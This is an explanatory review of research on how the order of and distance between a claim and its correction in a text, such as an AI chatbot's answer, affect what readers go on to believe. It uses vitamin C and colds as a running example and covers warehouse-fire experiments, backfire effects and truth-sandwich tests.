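# How the placement of counterevidence in an AI answer affects what readers go on to believe

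## What are the ways to arrange a claim and the evidence against it?

An AI chatbot's answer often contains both a claim and evidence against it. It may repeat a popular belief and add that the belief is false, or recommend something and list the exceptions. Either the claim or the evidence against it can come first, and the two can be side by side or several paragraphs apart. Readers forget part of what they read, so the arrangement might affect what they still believe a week or a month later. Psychologists and communication researchers have run experiments on such questions since at least the early 1960s, mostly with human-written texts. The few experiments that use AI answers are recent.

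Counterevidence is any evidence or argument in an answer that counts against a claim in the same answer. A correction is counterevidence that identifies a specific claim as false, with or without an explanation. A caveat is a short statement that limits a claim or casts doubt on it without arguing the point in full. A rebuttal supports a claim by replying to an objection. Proximity is the amount of text or time between a claim and the counterevidence to it.

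### One answer in five arrangements

One example is the question "Does taking vitamin C every day prevent colds?" For most people the answer is no. The main source is *Vitamin C for preventing and treating the common cold*, a 2013 review of placebo-controlled trials by Harri Hemilä and Elizabeth Chalker for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. In trials with 10,708 people from the general community, those who took at least 0.2 grams a day were 0.97 times as likely to catch a cold as those on a placebo (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.00). Larger doses do no better. *Vitamin C and Infections* gives a ratio of 0.99 for the six largest trials that used a gram or more a day. The one real exception is a group of 598 marathon runners, skiers and soldiers on subarctic exercises, for whom vitamin C roughly halved the risk. Hemilä and Chalker wrote an update in 2016,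 but Cochrane rejected it for reasons they dispute, so the 2013 review is still the current version.

An answer might contain two popular beliefs, the trial results against them, and a line of history. Here is that material with a warning first:

> Two popular ideas about vitamin C are false for most people. In trials, ordinary people who took it every day caught about as many colds as people on a placebo, even at doses of a gram or more. The ideas are that a daily dose prevents colds and that a gram or more protects best. The vitamin became a popular remedy in the 1970s, when the Nobel laureate Linus Pauling promoted it.

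With the correction straight after the claims, it becomes:

> Many people believe that a daily dose of vitamin C prevents colds and that a gram or more protects best. Both ideas are false for most people. In trials, ordinary people who took it every day caught about as many colds as people on a placebo, even at doses of a gram or more. The vitamin became a popular remedy in the 1970s, when the Nobel laureate Linus Pauling championed it.

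The writer can also weave a correction into each sentence:

> Since the Nobel laureate Linus Pauling championed vitamin C in the 1970s, many people have believed that a daily dose prevents colds, but in trials, ordinary people who took it caught about as many colds as people on a placebo. Many also believe that a gram or more protects best, but people who took that much also caught about as many colds as the placebo group.

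Or everything against the claims can wait for a caveat at the end:

> Many people believe that a daily dose of vitamin C prevents colds and that a gram or more protects best. The vitamin became a popular remedy in the 1970s, when the Nobel laureate Linus Pauling championed it. In trials, however, ordinary people who took it every day, even a gram or more, caught about as many colds as people on a placebo.

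In the last arrangement, the correction comes only in a later turn of the conversation. The first answer stops after the sentence about Pauling. The reader then asks another question, such as which fruits contain the most vitamin C, and the reply includes the trial results. A reader who leaves after the first answer doesn't see them.

The closing caveat above is unusually long because it has to include the same facts as the other versions. A more typical caveat would be "the evidence for this is limited". An experimenter who compares a caveat like that with a full correction changes both the amount and the placement of the counterevidence, and so can't tell which caused any difference in what readers believe.

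Misinformation researchers distinguish debunking from prebunking by timing. Debunking means correcting a false claim after a person has encountered it. Prebunking means warning about or refuting a false claim or misleading technique before the person encounters it. Most adults have already heard the claim about vitamin C and colds, so for them the warning-first answer is debunking, even though it puts the warning before the claim as prebunking does.

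Writers also combine these arrangements. *The Debunking Handbook 2020* (Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues, 2020), a consensus guide by 22 researchers, recommends the order fact, myth, fallacy, fact. The writer states what is true, warns that a myth is coming, mentions it once, explains how it misleads, and restates the truth. In the vitamin C example, the trial results would appear both before and after the false claim.

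### False claims, limited claims and open questions

The goal of an arrangement depends on the claim. For example, the belief that daily vitamin C prevents colds in the general population is false, and an answer repeats it only to correct it. The arrangement succeeds if the reader stops believing the claim and does not return to it later. The known risk is the continued influence effect, in which a claim keeps shaping a person's reasoning after it has been corrected.

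Other claims are sound but have limits. Regular vitamin C shortens colds by 8% in adults and 14% in children, according to a Cochrane review of 31 comparisons covering 9,745 colds. For an adult with a seven-day cold, that is about half a day. There was no consistent effect in seven comparisons where people started taking it after their first symptoms. *Market analysis of vitamin C-containing dietary supplements in Germany and the USA* reports a further limit from a later meta-analysis by Hemilä and Chalker, in which severe symptoms ended sooner but mild ones did not. The reader should keep the claim and its limits together, because it would be wrong to conclude either that vitamin C does nothing for colds or that it will end one in two days.

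On some questions both sides have a case, such as whether a person who has just caught a cold should try vitamin C. The inconsistent results of those seven comparisons count against it. In its favor, adults in one large trial benefited from an 8-gram dose at the onset of symptoms, two trials of five-day courses also showed a benefit, and the vitamin is cheap and safe. The reviewers suggested that patients might test it individually, and asked for more trials. A text that gives arguments for and against is a two-sided message, and it is refutational if it also answers the opposing arguments. Neither side needs correcting here, but readers may give more weight to whatever they read first (primacy) or last (recency), even though the order is no reason to believe either side.

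An arrangement that works for one claim can therefore fail for another. A blunt opening warning might help a reader give up the idea that vitamin C prevents colds. The same warning before the claim that vitamin C shortens colds might lead the reader to give up a true belief.

### How researchers measure belief

The simplest measure is a belief rating. In *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020), people rated claims from 0 ("certainly false") to 10 ("certainly true"). Other researchers use a four-point scale, or just yes and no.

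Ratings have a weakness because the question repeats the claim, which may remind readers of the correction. People can also answer correctly but still act on the false claim. Lewandowsky and colleagues describe someone who hears that a relative got food poisoning at a restaurant, later accepts that this was wrong, and still avoids eating there.

Inference questions are meant to detect this by testing something that follows from the claim without mentioning the claim. For vitamin C, a researcher might ask how much a school could cut winter absences by handing out tablets every morning. Ecker and colleagues wrote two inference statements for each claim and asked people to rate their agreement from 0 to 10. These statements came before the belief ratings so that the ratings could not act as a reminder.

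Readers answer some inference questions in their own words. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, used a fictional report of a warehouse fire in 15 short messages. The sixth message implied that carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders had contributed to the fire, and for some readers the thirteenth withdrew this. Readers then answered six questions such as "Why did the fire spread so quickly?", and coders gave a point for each answer that blamed the paint or the gas. Because such a score means little alone, researchers usually compare it with the score of people who read the claim without a correction or never read the claim. Multiple-choice versions are easier to run online, but a list of options that includes the false cause may itself remind readers of it.

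All these measures can mislead if the researcher asks only about false claims. Suppose a warning lowers a reader's rating of a false claim from 4 to 3 and of a true one from 7 to 6. The reader has become more suspicious but no better at telling true claims from false ones. Researchers can check for this by measuring discernment, the average rating of true claims minus the average rating of false ones, which stays at 3 in this example. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) investigated this side effect in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) calculated discernment for 194,438 people in 40 countries and found that people can generally tell true news from false. It also found higher discernment in studies that used four-point scales than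 in those that used yes-or-no questions, so comparing scores from different scales requires care.

### What an effect size of 0.1 or 0.5 means

Because scales differ, researchers convert results into an effect size, usually Cohen's d. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

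*Investigative Interviewing Research* converts a d of 0.5 into quantities that are easier to understand, and the same formulas give the values for 0.1. The table also lists the sample size a simple two-group experiment needs for an 80% chance of detecting each effect.

| | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap on a 0–10 scale, if the standard deviation is 2 | 0.2 points | 1 point |
| Overlap between the two groups' scores | 96% | 80% |
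| Share of the lower group that scores below the higher group's average | 54% | 69% |
| Chance that a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower | 53% | 64% |
| People needed in each group | about 1,570 | about 64 |

The bottom row matters when an experiment finds no effect of order. With 100 people in each group, an experimenter can usually rule out a difference of 0.5 but learns almost nothing about whether there is a difference of 0.1.

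By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* calls these values arbitrary and points out that an intervention that reliably lowers suicide rates would matter at a d of 0.1. For social psychology, *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* cites 0.15, 0.36 and 0.65 instead. The closest yardstick for the arrangement of a text is *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021), which reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that a persuasive writer faces, such as whether to tell a story or to mention the other side. The average effect of a choice was typically a correlation of about 0.10, or a d of about 0.2, and the option that was better on average could still do worse in a new study. By that standard, a placement effect near 0.2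 would be ordinary and one of 0.5 would be surprising.

### Why an immediate rating cannot show what is retained

A delayed test measures belief days or weeks after reading. Ecker and colleagues showed participants obscure false claims, then the same claims tagged "FALSE". One group answered inference questions roughly a minute later, and another answered the same questions after a week. On a ten-point scale, where higher scores mean reasoning more in line with the false claim, the first group scored 3.49 and the second 4.98. People who had seen neither the claims nor the corrections scored 5.01. The corrections seemed at first to make people much more sceptical than if they had never seen the claims, but after a week this difference had disappeared.

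The corrections still helped after a week. People who read the claims with no correction scored 5.22 immediately and 5.51 a week later. Compared with that group, the benefit of a correction shrank from 1.73 points to 0.53, a little under a third of its original size.

Testing readers immediately can miss differences between arrangements that emerge later. In *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025) compared two correction formats. One repeated a headline's false detail and labelled it as false, and the other added the true detail after it. Right after reading, the two formats were about equally effective, with a d of at most 0.07. After a week, the format with both details was more effective by a d of 0.21, and after a month by at least that much. It also stayed on screen for 16 seconds rather than 8, which may account for part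 of the gap. The researchers explain the difference by co-activation. A reader who has the claim and its correction in mind at the same time notices the conflict, and is more likely to remember later that there was a correction.

The ranking can even reverse over time. *Pre-service and In-service Teachers' Metacognitive Knowledge of Learning Strategies* describes a classic experiment in which one group read a text twice and another read it once and then wrote down what they remembered. The group that reread the text did better on a test after five minutes, but the group that wrote from memory did better after two days or a week. The experiment tested memory for a text rather than belief in a claim, but belief in a correction depends partly on remembering it.

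A message can also become more persuasive in the time after someone reads it. This sleeper effect can occur when the message comes with a discounting cue, such as a disclaimer or an unreliable source, that gives readers a reason to distrust it. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* explains that the message becomes more persuasive as readers stop connecting it with the cue in memory. A rating taken immediately after reading would miss this increase.

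One problem with delayed tests is that people drop out. Of the 570 people who started the month-long experiment by Wahlheim and colleagues, 369 remained in the analysis. Of the other 201, 57 had not returned for the second session. If less interested readers are more likely to drop out, the results a month later mainly describe the more interested ones.

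## Why does a claim keep its influence after it has been refuted?

People can accurately repeat a correction when asked and still reason from the claim it corrected. The classic evidence comes from studies that used a story about a warehouse fire, which Connor Desai and Reimers later adapted for the web. Psychologists explain this effect in several ways, which have different implications for where a correction should go.

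### The warehouse-fire experiments

A. L. Wilkes and M. Leatherbarrow published the first version of this experiment in 1988. Participants read 13 short messages about a fire, one at a time, and could not turn back. The fifth message said that a closet contained cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders. The twelfth said that the closet had been empty. After a short delay, participants answered questions such as "What was the possible cause of the toxic fumes?" About 30% still relied on the paint and gas in their answers, and 97% of those people recalled the correction.

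One possible reason is that the correction came too late. By the twelfth message, a reader may have decided that the owners were careless, and can keep believing this after learning that the closet was empty. In *Memory and Discredited Information*, Johnson and Seifert (1992) tested this idea by dividing 64 students into three groups and varying when they read the correction. One group read it immediately after the claim, as the sixth message, and another read it as the twelfth. The control group never read about paint or gas, and learned in the fifth message that the closet was empty. The students then wrote a summary, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task, and answered ten factual questions and ten inference questions. Finally, they answered two questions about whether they had noticed a correction.

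The immediate correction worked no better than the late one. Students who received it referred to the paint and gas 3.5 times on average, compared with 2.7 times for the late group and 1.0 for the control group. The difference between the immediate and late groups was not statistically significant, but both differed clearly from the control group. Everyone in the late group and 91% of the immediate group recalled the correction, and the pattern was the same without the few students who did not recall it.

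The immediate group read the correction before the story described any feature of the fire that paint or gas could explain. These students must have used the withdrawn claim after reading the correction, either as they read on or when they answered the questions. So conclusions drawn before the correction can't fully explain the claim's continued influence.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of distance between a claim and its correction. It shows that a correction right next to a claim can fail to remove the claim's influence. But with about 21 students per group, it could reliably detect only a difference of about d = 0.9 or larger between the two corrections, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from placing the correction closer.

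Johnson and Seifert extended the work in the 1994 paper that gave the continued influence effect its name. More than 90% of their participants referred to the paint or gas at least once. That figure overstates the effect, because some people think of flammable materials unprompted; the control group averaged 1.0 such references. When the correction came with another cause for the fire, participants referred to the paint and gas about as rarely as people who had never read about them. In most later experiments, an alternative cause has reduced the claim's influence but not eliminated it.

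*I know It's false* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) repeated one of the 1994 experiments online with 44 French speakers. For each of six inference questions, participants divided ten points among four possible answers, one of which relied on the paint and gas. Those who had read the claim and its correction gave that answer 21.7 of the 60 points, and those who had read neither gave it 15.8, close to the 15 that an even split would produce. The effect size was 0.69, less than half of the original 1.52. The sample was small, so the true effect size could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 1.29.

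### How much influence remains after a correction

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, differ widely on how much influence a claim keeps after it is corrected. *Debunking* (Chan and colleagues, 2017) combined 52 samples with 6,878 people. Corrections had a large effect (d = 1.14 to 1.33), but the influence that survived them was also large (d = 0.75 to 1.06). *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) combined 32 studies with 6,527 people and found that the remaining influence was equivalent to a correlation of 0.05, or a d of about 0.1, which is barely distinguishable from zero.

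An average that small can hide large differences between experiments. In the warehouse experiments, people who read a claim and its correction reasoned quite differently from people who never read the claim. In the week-long experiment by Ecker and colleagues, the two groups scored nearly the same. A corrected claim will therefore probably keep some influence, but how much depends heavily on the material and on how researchers measure it.

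Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked less well when they came some time after the claim, or when people had already encountered the claim several times. Chan and colleagues found that a claim kept more of its influence when people had thought of their own reasons to believe it. Detailed corrections were associated with a larger corrective effect but also, surprisingly, with more lasting influence from the claim. These findings come from comparing studies that differed in many other ways, so the result about time suggests that the distance between a claim and its correction matters, but isn't a direct test of that.

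Researchers still dispute whether corrections work on average for scientific topics. The review *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* cites a newer meta-analysis that found no significant effect. L. H. Butler and colleagues challenged that meta-analysis, and two of its authors, Chan and Albarracin, responded in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025). The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, is more favorable. It concludes that debunking generally reduces false beliefs without eliminating them, and works best when it includes a detailed explanation of why the claim is wrong.

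### The correction leaves a gap

As people read about an event, they build a mental model of what happened and why. In the warehouse story, paint and gas explain the fumes, the explosions and the intense heat. The correction removes that cause without supplying another. According to the mental-model explanation, readers would rather keep a complete but partly false story than accept an incomplete one.

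The benefit of naming another cause supports this explanation. So does a second experiment by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow, in which corrections succeeded when the false information was not central to the story. *To be continued* provides more direct support from six experiments with 1,446 people. Participants often relied on misinformation they recognized as misleading and gave its explanatory value as a reason, which poor memory alone can't account for.

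Explaining how an error arose does not seem to make a correction more effective. Such an explanation could plausibly help, because a reader who learns only that a report was wrong may wonder why anyone made it, and may not see why the second report deserves more trust. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022) tested this in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, in which 365 people read the fire story as tweets. Some corrections attributed the false report to a lie and others to an honest mistake, but neither kind worked detectably better than a plain correction. Readers seem to lack a cause of the fire, which an account of the error does not supply.

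If this explanation is right, a correction's content matters more than its position. A correction that gives the true cause can fill the gap anywhere, but it should work best before the claim, because the reader then already has a complete story and doesn't need the false part. Simply denying the claim leaves the same gap wherever the denial appears. The distance between the claim and the correction should matter only if the reader uses the claim to explain other things before reaching the correction.

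The vitamin C example has a similar gap. Someone who took tablets at the first sneeze and soon felt better can credit the tablets. Learning that vitamin C does not work leaves them without an explanation for the recovery, unless they also learn that most colds clear up on their own within days.

### The reader remembers the claim but not the correction, or not its target

Other psychologists think the failure happens when a person answers the question, which is called the selective retrieval account. A question about toxic fumes may bring the paint and gas to mind automatically, while recalling the correction takes effort and may fail. This account can be consistent with the warehouse results, even though nearly everyone recalled the correction. They recalled it in a summary or when asked about corrections, and a person can do that without thinking of the correction while explaining the fumes.

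On this account, the claim and the correction compete in memory. A correction at the end of an answer should have an advantage right after reading because it is more recent. After a few weeks both are old, so the advantage should mostly disappear. Text between the claim and the correction should make the correction less effective, because readers are more likely to store the two as separate memories, and a question can then bring back one without the other.

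Readers may also remember that something was false but forget what. *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure* explains this through source monitoring, the idea that people can remember what a statement said separately from where it came from. Readers can likewise remember a statement without remembering whether it was labeled false. Suppose an answer lists six beliefs about vitamin C and labels three of them false. A week later, a reader may recognize all six and remember that some were wrong, but have to guess which.

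To prevent such confusion, each label needs to be attached to its own claim. Whether it comes just before or just after the claim should make little difference. A general warning above the list or a caveat below it should work poorly, because readers have to work out which items it applies to. Separating a label from its claim should cause the most confusion when other claims come between them.

### Familiarity and the fear that corrections backfire

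Repetition makes a statement seem more true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and it occurs even when the statement contradicts something the person knows. One explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Another is that people assume a statement they have often heard is widely accepted.

The effect of a single exposure is small and unreliable. Ecker and colleagues showed people obscure false claims with no label. A week later, they rated the claims 5.06 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.29 among people who had never seen them. A test right after reading showed no increase, and in an earlier experiment by the same team, the effect appeared for true claims but not for false ones.

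A correction usually has to repeat the claim, so it may make the claim more familiar. If familiarity were the only cause of continued influence, neither the order of the claim and correction nor the distance between them would matter. Every mention of the claim would do some harm, and the harm would appear later, when memory of the correction has faded but the claim still seems familiar.

Some researchers feared that this harm could outweigh the benefit of the correction and make people believe the claim more than if no one had corrected it. This is called the familiarity backfire effect. The best-known evidence is an unpublished study in which Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz gave people a flyer that contrasted myths and facts about the flu vaccine. Half an hour later, participants misremembered a substantial share of the myths as facts, and they viewed the vaccine less favorably than people who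 had not seen the flyer. Educators and journalists were then advised not to repeat myths.

Later experiments mostly contradict that fear. Cameron and colleagues tested the same flyer with a one-week delay, and it reduced misconceptions more than any of their other materials. The least effective version gave only the facts, without the myths. Swire and colleagues included older adults and waited up to three weeks, because familiarity should have the most influence relative to memory of the correction under those conditions. Belief in the myths still stayed below its starting level.

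A correction should be most likely to backfire when the claim is new to the reader, because the first mention adds the most familiarity. Ecker and colleagues tested this by comparing people who saw obscure claims only with a "FALSE" tag to people who saw nothing. Their first experiment, with 371 people, found a backfire effect after a week. Their second, with 939 people, found none, and the two groups scored 4.99 and 5.01 for reasoning in line with the false claims. In a third, some participants memorized patterns of dots while reading the corrections, which should have made the corrections harder to remember. They scored 5.08, compared with 5.11 for people who saw nothing.

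Two studies by Pluviano and colleagues seemed to provide better evidence for backfire. In both, a list of vaccine myths and facts increased belief in the myths after a week. But the studies had only 120 and 60 participants and measured each outcome with a single question. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, repeated the 2017 study with 380 people and seven questions per outcome, and found no backfire. Right after reading the myths and facts, 5% of people had moved toward the misconceptions, compared with 20% of a control group that read unrelated health advice. After a week, the figures were 12% and 10%. The researchers also tested a list of myths labeled as myths, with no facts. This list should have been the most likely to backfire, but it neither backfired nor clearly helped.

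The early evidence for backfire was misleading. The most cited study is unpublished, and studies that use small samples and a single question can easily produce a chance result. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson also point out that many reports of backfire only showed a correction wearing off, with belief returning toward its starting level. That is disappointing, but it leaves no one worse off than before the correction.

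Corrections may backfire when people doubt them. In *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, corrections of claims that people had never seen generally did not backfire, even after a week. But when the researchers chose stories that made people doubt the correction, some backfire appeared in open-ended answers, though not on rating scales. For example, a city spokesperson's denial may make a distrustful reader more suspicious. Distrust of the speaker explains this effect better than familiarity with the claim does.

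Familiarity with a claim could still weaken a correction without reversing it. Ecker and colleagues suggest that familiarity may have cancelled out whatever effect their "FALSE" tags still had after a week. If so, an AI answer that raises an obscure myth only to label it false may do no harm but little lasting good.

### The reader has to notice the conflict

According to the last explanation, repetition is useful. Panayiota Kendeou, an educational psychologist, and her colleagues developed the Knowledge Revision Components framework to explain how a text can change what a reader believes. It is based on the assumption that people can't erase a false claim from memory, but a text can make the claim less likely to come to mind and guide their reasoning.

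The correction must first bring the claim to mind, so that both are active at once (co-activation). The reader then notices the conflict and stores the two together, so remembering the claim tends to bring back the correction. Facts and reasons that support the correction give it more connections in memory. When a later question brings both to mind, they compete, and the reader increasingly relies on the correct information because it is better connected. *Strategies to correct vaccine misinformation on social media for pregnant women* describes this as a gradual weakening of the misconception.

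This framework is consistent with much of the other evidence. An alternative cause gives the correct information more connections, and a correction stored together with the claim is less likely to be missing when the claim comes to mind. In a result that fits this account, *Memory and belief updating following complete and partial reminders of fake news* (Kemp, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) reports that people had more accurate memories and beliefs when they remembered both a false headline and its correction. This is only a correlation, however, and people with good memories might have more accurate memories and beliefs anyway.

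Co-activation implies that order should make little difference when a claim and its correction are next to each other. Distance should matter a great deal, because the reader may no longer be thinking of the claim when the correction arrives. A correction that restates the claim could solve this problem even several paragraphs later. A warning far ahead of the claim should be less effective, because the reader must still remember it on reaching the claim.

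### What the explanations predict

The explanations are compatible, and more than one process may operate in the same reader. But each makes its own predictions about the arrangement of a text:

| Explanation | Order | Distance | Restating the claim in the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in the mental model | A true explanation works best before the claim; a bare denial does poorly anywhere | Matters only if readers build on the claim in between | Little effect |
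| Claim retrieved without its correction | A correction at the end does better at first, then loses its advantage | Farther apart is worse | Harmful if it makes the claim easier to retrieve |
| Familiarity taken for truth | No effect | No effect | Harmful, especially after a delay |
| Confusion about what was false | Little effect if each claim has its own label | Farther apart is worse, especially with other claims in between | Helpful, because it ties the label to the claim |
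| Co-activation | Little effect when the two are side by side | Farther apart is worse, unless the correction restates the claim | Helpful |

The warehouse experiments can't distinguish between most of these predictions, because participants answered the questions within minutes of reading. The harm from familiarity and the benefit of co-activation should both be clearer after a delay.

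## Should a correction come before, beside or after the false claim?

Researchers have tested this by giving people the same claim and correction in different orders. In one large experiment with news headlines, corrections worked best when they came after the claim. In most experiments with full explanations, which are closer to what an AI chatbot writes, order made little difference, although readers may do slightly worse when a text ends on the false claim.

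### One-word tags on news headlines

In *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (2021), Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues showed 2,683 people 36 headlines from social media, half true and half fabricated. Some people saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some saw it alongside the headline, and some saw it just after. A control group saw no tags. Everyone rated the accuracy of each headline from 1 ("not at all accurate") to 4 ("very accurate"), then rated the same headlines again a week later without tags.

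The table compares each group's answers after a week with the control group's. The researchers ran the experiment twice, and tags before the headline had mixed results.

| When the tag appeared | Misclassified headlines | Average rating of false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Before the headline | 6.6% more in the first experiment, 5.7% fewer in the second | 0.04 points higher (not significant) |
| With the headline | 8.6% fewer | 0.08 points lower |
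| After the headline | 25.3% fewer | 0.12 points lower |

The middle column combines two kinds of error, believing a false headline and doubting a true one. For false headlines alone, tags after the headline lowered belief by only 0.04 points more than tags alongside it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Tags before the headline were less effective than either. Tags after the headline did much better overall mainly because of their effect on true headlines. "True" tags in every position made people more likely to believe a true headline a week later, but those after the headline helped most.

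The experiment is evidence against putting a label before a false claim in an answer, but it is not good evidence that a label after the claim works better than one beside it. Even the best placement changed the average rating of a false headline by only about an eighth of a point.

Only the people who saw the tags last had judged each headline before learning whether it was true, so they learned from the tag whether they had been right. Brashier and colleagues think this feedback explains the result, because people remember a correction better when it surprises them, for example after they have confidently given a wrong answer. They add that people who scroll without assessing accuracy may form weaker first impressions, which would shrink the advantage of later tags.

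Chatbot users seldom stop to rate a claim before reading the next sentence. Someone who asks whether vitamin C prevents colds may already have an opinion, in which case the answer serves as feedback on it. But that person formed the opinion before reading the answer, so the order of sentences within the answer shouldn't matter much for this feedback.

The early tags had a different disadvantage. They appeared on a separate screen, so people learned that something was false before they knew what it was. Brashier and colleagues suggest that some people then ignored the headline and never stored it in memory as false. A sentence such as "It is false that vitamin C prevents colds" avoids this problem because, although "false" comes first, the reader gets the label and the claim together, much like the people who saw the tag alongside the headline.

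Brashier and colleagues conclude from this result that false claims keep their influence because people store both the claim and the correction and later forget the correction. If the main problem were that people refuse to change their minds, a tag before the headline should have worked best, because readers would have had nothing to revise, but it worked worst. The result fits the selective retrieval account better than the idea that readers cling to their first version of events.

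### Full explanations

Unlike a tag on a headline, an AI answer usually explains why a claim is wrong, and the explanation can come before or after the claim. In the myth-first format, the reader sees the false claim, then a label, then the explanation. In the fact-first format, the explanation comes first, so the reader knows what is true before seeing the false claim. The facts-only format never mentions the false claim, to avoid making it more familiar.

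Each format had supporters, but *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to compare them under controlled conditions, in four experiments.

In the first experiment, 588 Americans read an article in which some scientists presented evidence that humans are warming the climate and others rejected it. Participants then read a correction of about 560 words, which addressed the claims that scientists still disagree about the cause of global warming and that the sun is responsible. They answered questions immediately afterwards.

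| | Myth first | Fact first | Facts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of climate beliefs (1 to 5) | 3.54 | 3.64 | 3.50 |
| Estimated share of climate scientists who agree that humans cause warming | 77% | 89% | 88% |
| Estimated human contribution to warming since 1880 | 58% | 64% | 62% |

Only the estimates of scientific agreement differed reliably. The corrections gave the true figure as 97%, and estimates from people who read the fact first were 12 points closer to it than estimates from people who read the myth first (d of about 0.45). This is the strongest result in favor of the fact-first format, but it comes from a single question. People who read only the facts did just as well as those who read the fact first, so the gap may have arisen because the myth-first text opened by stating that there was no consensus. Estimates also varied more among people who read the myth first, which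 would be expected if a minority of them had believed that opening statement.

The second experiment used an online course on climate science denial. Each of the 1,002 students saw four lectures, two with the myth first and two with the fact first. The researchers made both versions of each lecture from the same videos. Students answered the same questions in the first and sixth weeks, so the final test came roughly one to four weeks after each lecture. Average scores rose from 4.31 to 4.56 out of 5, and the two orders worked equally well. The data were 37 times as likely if order had no effect on learning as if it had one. However, the students knew most of the material at the start, which left little room for one order to outperform the other.

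For the other two experiments, the researchers wrote corrections of about 65 words each to myths about the brain, alcohol, animals, hypnotism and flu. One was that alcohol promotes sleep. The myth-first version stated this, labeled it a myth, and explained that alcohol disrupts REM sleep and wakes people during the night. The fact-first version opened with the same explanation and ended with the sentence "It is a MYTH that alcohol promotes sleep."

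The third experiment tested 99 people immediately after they finished reading. Every format lowered belief in the myths compared with belief in myths on topics the participant had not read about, and no format was reliably better than another. With so few people, this is weak evidence that the formats were equally effective.

The fourth experiment tested 197 students after one or three weeks. This time, students believed the myths less after the myth-first format than after the fact-first format (p = 0.007), and relied on them less when answering inference questions (p = 0.008). The facts-only format worked about as well as the myth-first one. If familiarity were the main reason myths continue to influence people, the facts-only format should have worked best, especially after a delay.

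The myth-first format had a small advantage, but reading a correction at all mattered far more than its format. Differences between the formats accounted for at most about 2% of the variation in scores that other factors in the analysis did not explain. The figure rose to 28% when the researchers included the topics that students had not read about.

In the fourth experiment, each student read three corrected myths and no true statements about one topic. Students later rated true statements about that topic as less believable than true statements about a topic they had not read about. They may have assumed that anything they heard about the first topic was false. Swire-Thompson and colleagues caution that the result could be an artifact of the test, which mixed corrected myths with new statements on the same topic. If the effect is real, a chatbot that lists six false beliefs about vitamin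 C and nothing true could make readers doubt that the vitamin does anything.

### The truth sandwich

A truth sandwich is a correction that places the false claim, labeled as false, between two blocks of accurate information. The *Debunking Handbook*, by Lewandowsky and colleagues, recommends a version that also explains how the myth misleads: fact, myth, fallacy, fact. The reasoning is that people give extra weight to what they read first and last, so the myth should be in neither position. When the handbook appeared in 2020, there was hardly any direct evidence that this order was better than others.

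The largest test since then, *How to debunk misinformation?* (Kotz, Giese and König, 2023), had 4,906 participants who were representative of the German population. The texts were about 200 words long and covered the safety of COVID-19 vaccines and of genetically modified food. Half the participants read a truth sandwich, and the others read the same paragraphs with the one about the myth moved to the top.

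The texts reduced agreement with the myths in both orders. Readers of the vaccine text agreed with vaccine myths 0.41 points less on a seven-point scale than readers of the food text did (d = 0.25). The food text lowered agreement with food myths by 0.66 points (d = 0.51). As a check, the researchers asked about a vitamin C myth that neither text mentioned, and agreement with it was the same in both groups.

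The order of the paragraphs had no detectable effect on agreement with the myths or on how understandable, trustworthy or persuasive readers found the text. About 1,200 people read each version on each topic, enough to detect a difference of roughly d = 0.11. But participants answered right after reading, so a difference could still appear later.

*The Truth Sandwich Format Does Not Enhance the Correction of Misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Butler and Rapp, 2025) filled that gap. Swire-Thompson and Rapp had also helped write the handbook. In two experiments with 1,046 people, the researchers tested corrections of claims about cancer, such as the claim that artificial sweeteners increase the risk. Each participant read some corrections as truth sandwiches and others with the myth first, and saw some claims without a correction.

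*Supplementary Materials for Truth Sandwich* gives the full wording of the corrections. Each had three short paragraphs, and the formats differed only in the order of the first two. In both formats, "this is false" came straight after the claim, and the last paragraph gave further facts. The comparison therefore tests only one part of the advice, which is to open with a fact.

Swire-Thompson, Butler and Rapp found that opening with a fact did not help. Both formats were highly effective, and neither was better immediately or after two weeks. Their statistical tests gave positive evidence that the formats were equally effective, which is more informative than simply failing to find a difference.

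The researchers also examined the third of participants who were most sympathetic to alternative medicine, because such people are more likely to believe false claims about cancer. Order made no difference for this group either. With either format, these participants still found claims less believable after two weeks if they had been corrected, but their answers to questions about decisions, such as whether they would avoid artificial sweeteners, no longer differed reliably between corrected and uncorrected claims.

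A Dutch experiment was less favorable to the truth sandwich. In *Beyond Belief Correction*, Tulin, Hameleers and colleagues (2025) worked with professional fact-checkers on articles about the claim that the order in which people eat the foods in a meal affects their weight. They randomly assigned 752 people to read a truth sandwich, one of four conventional fact-checks, or nothing. On a five-point scale, readers of the truth sandwich rated the claim 0.16 points more credible than people who read nothing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The conventional fact-checks lowered the rating by 0.05 to 0.39 points, and only the largest reduction was clearly significant.

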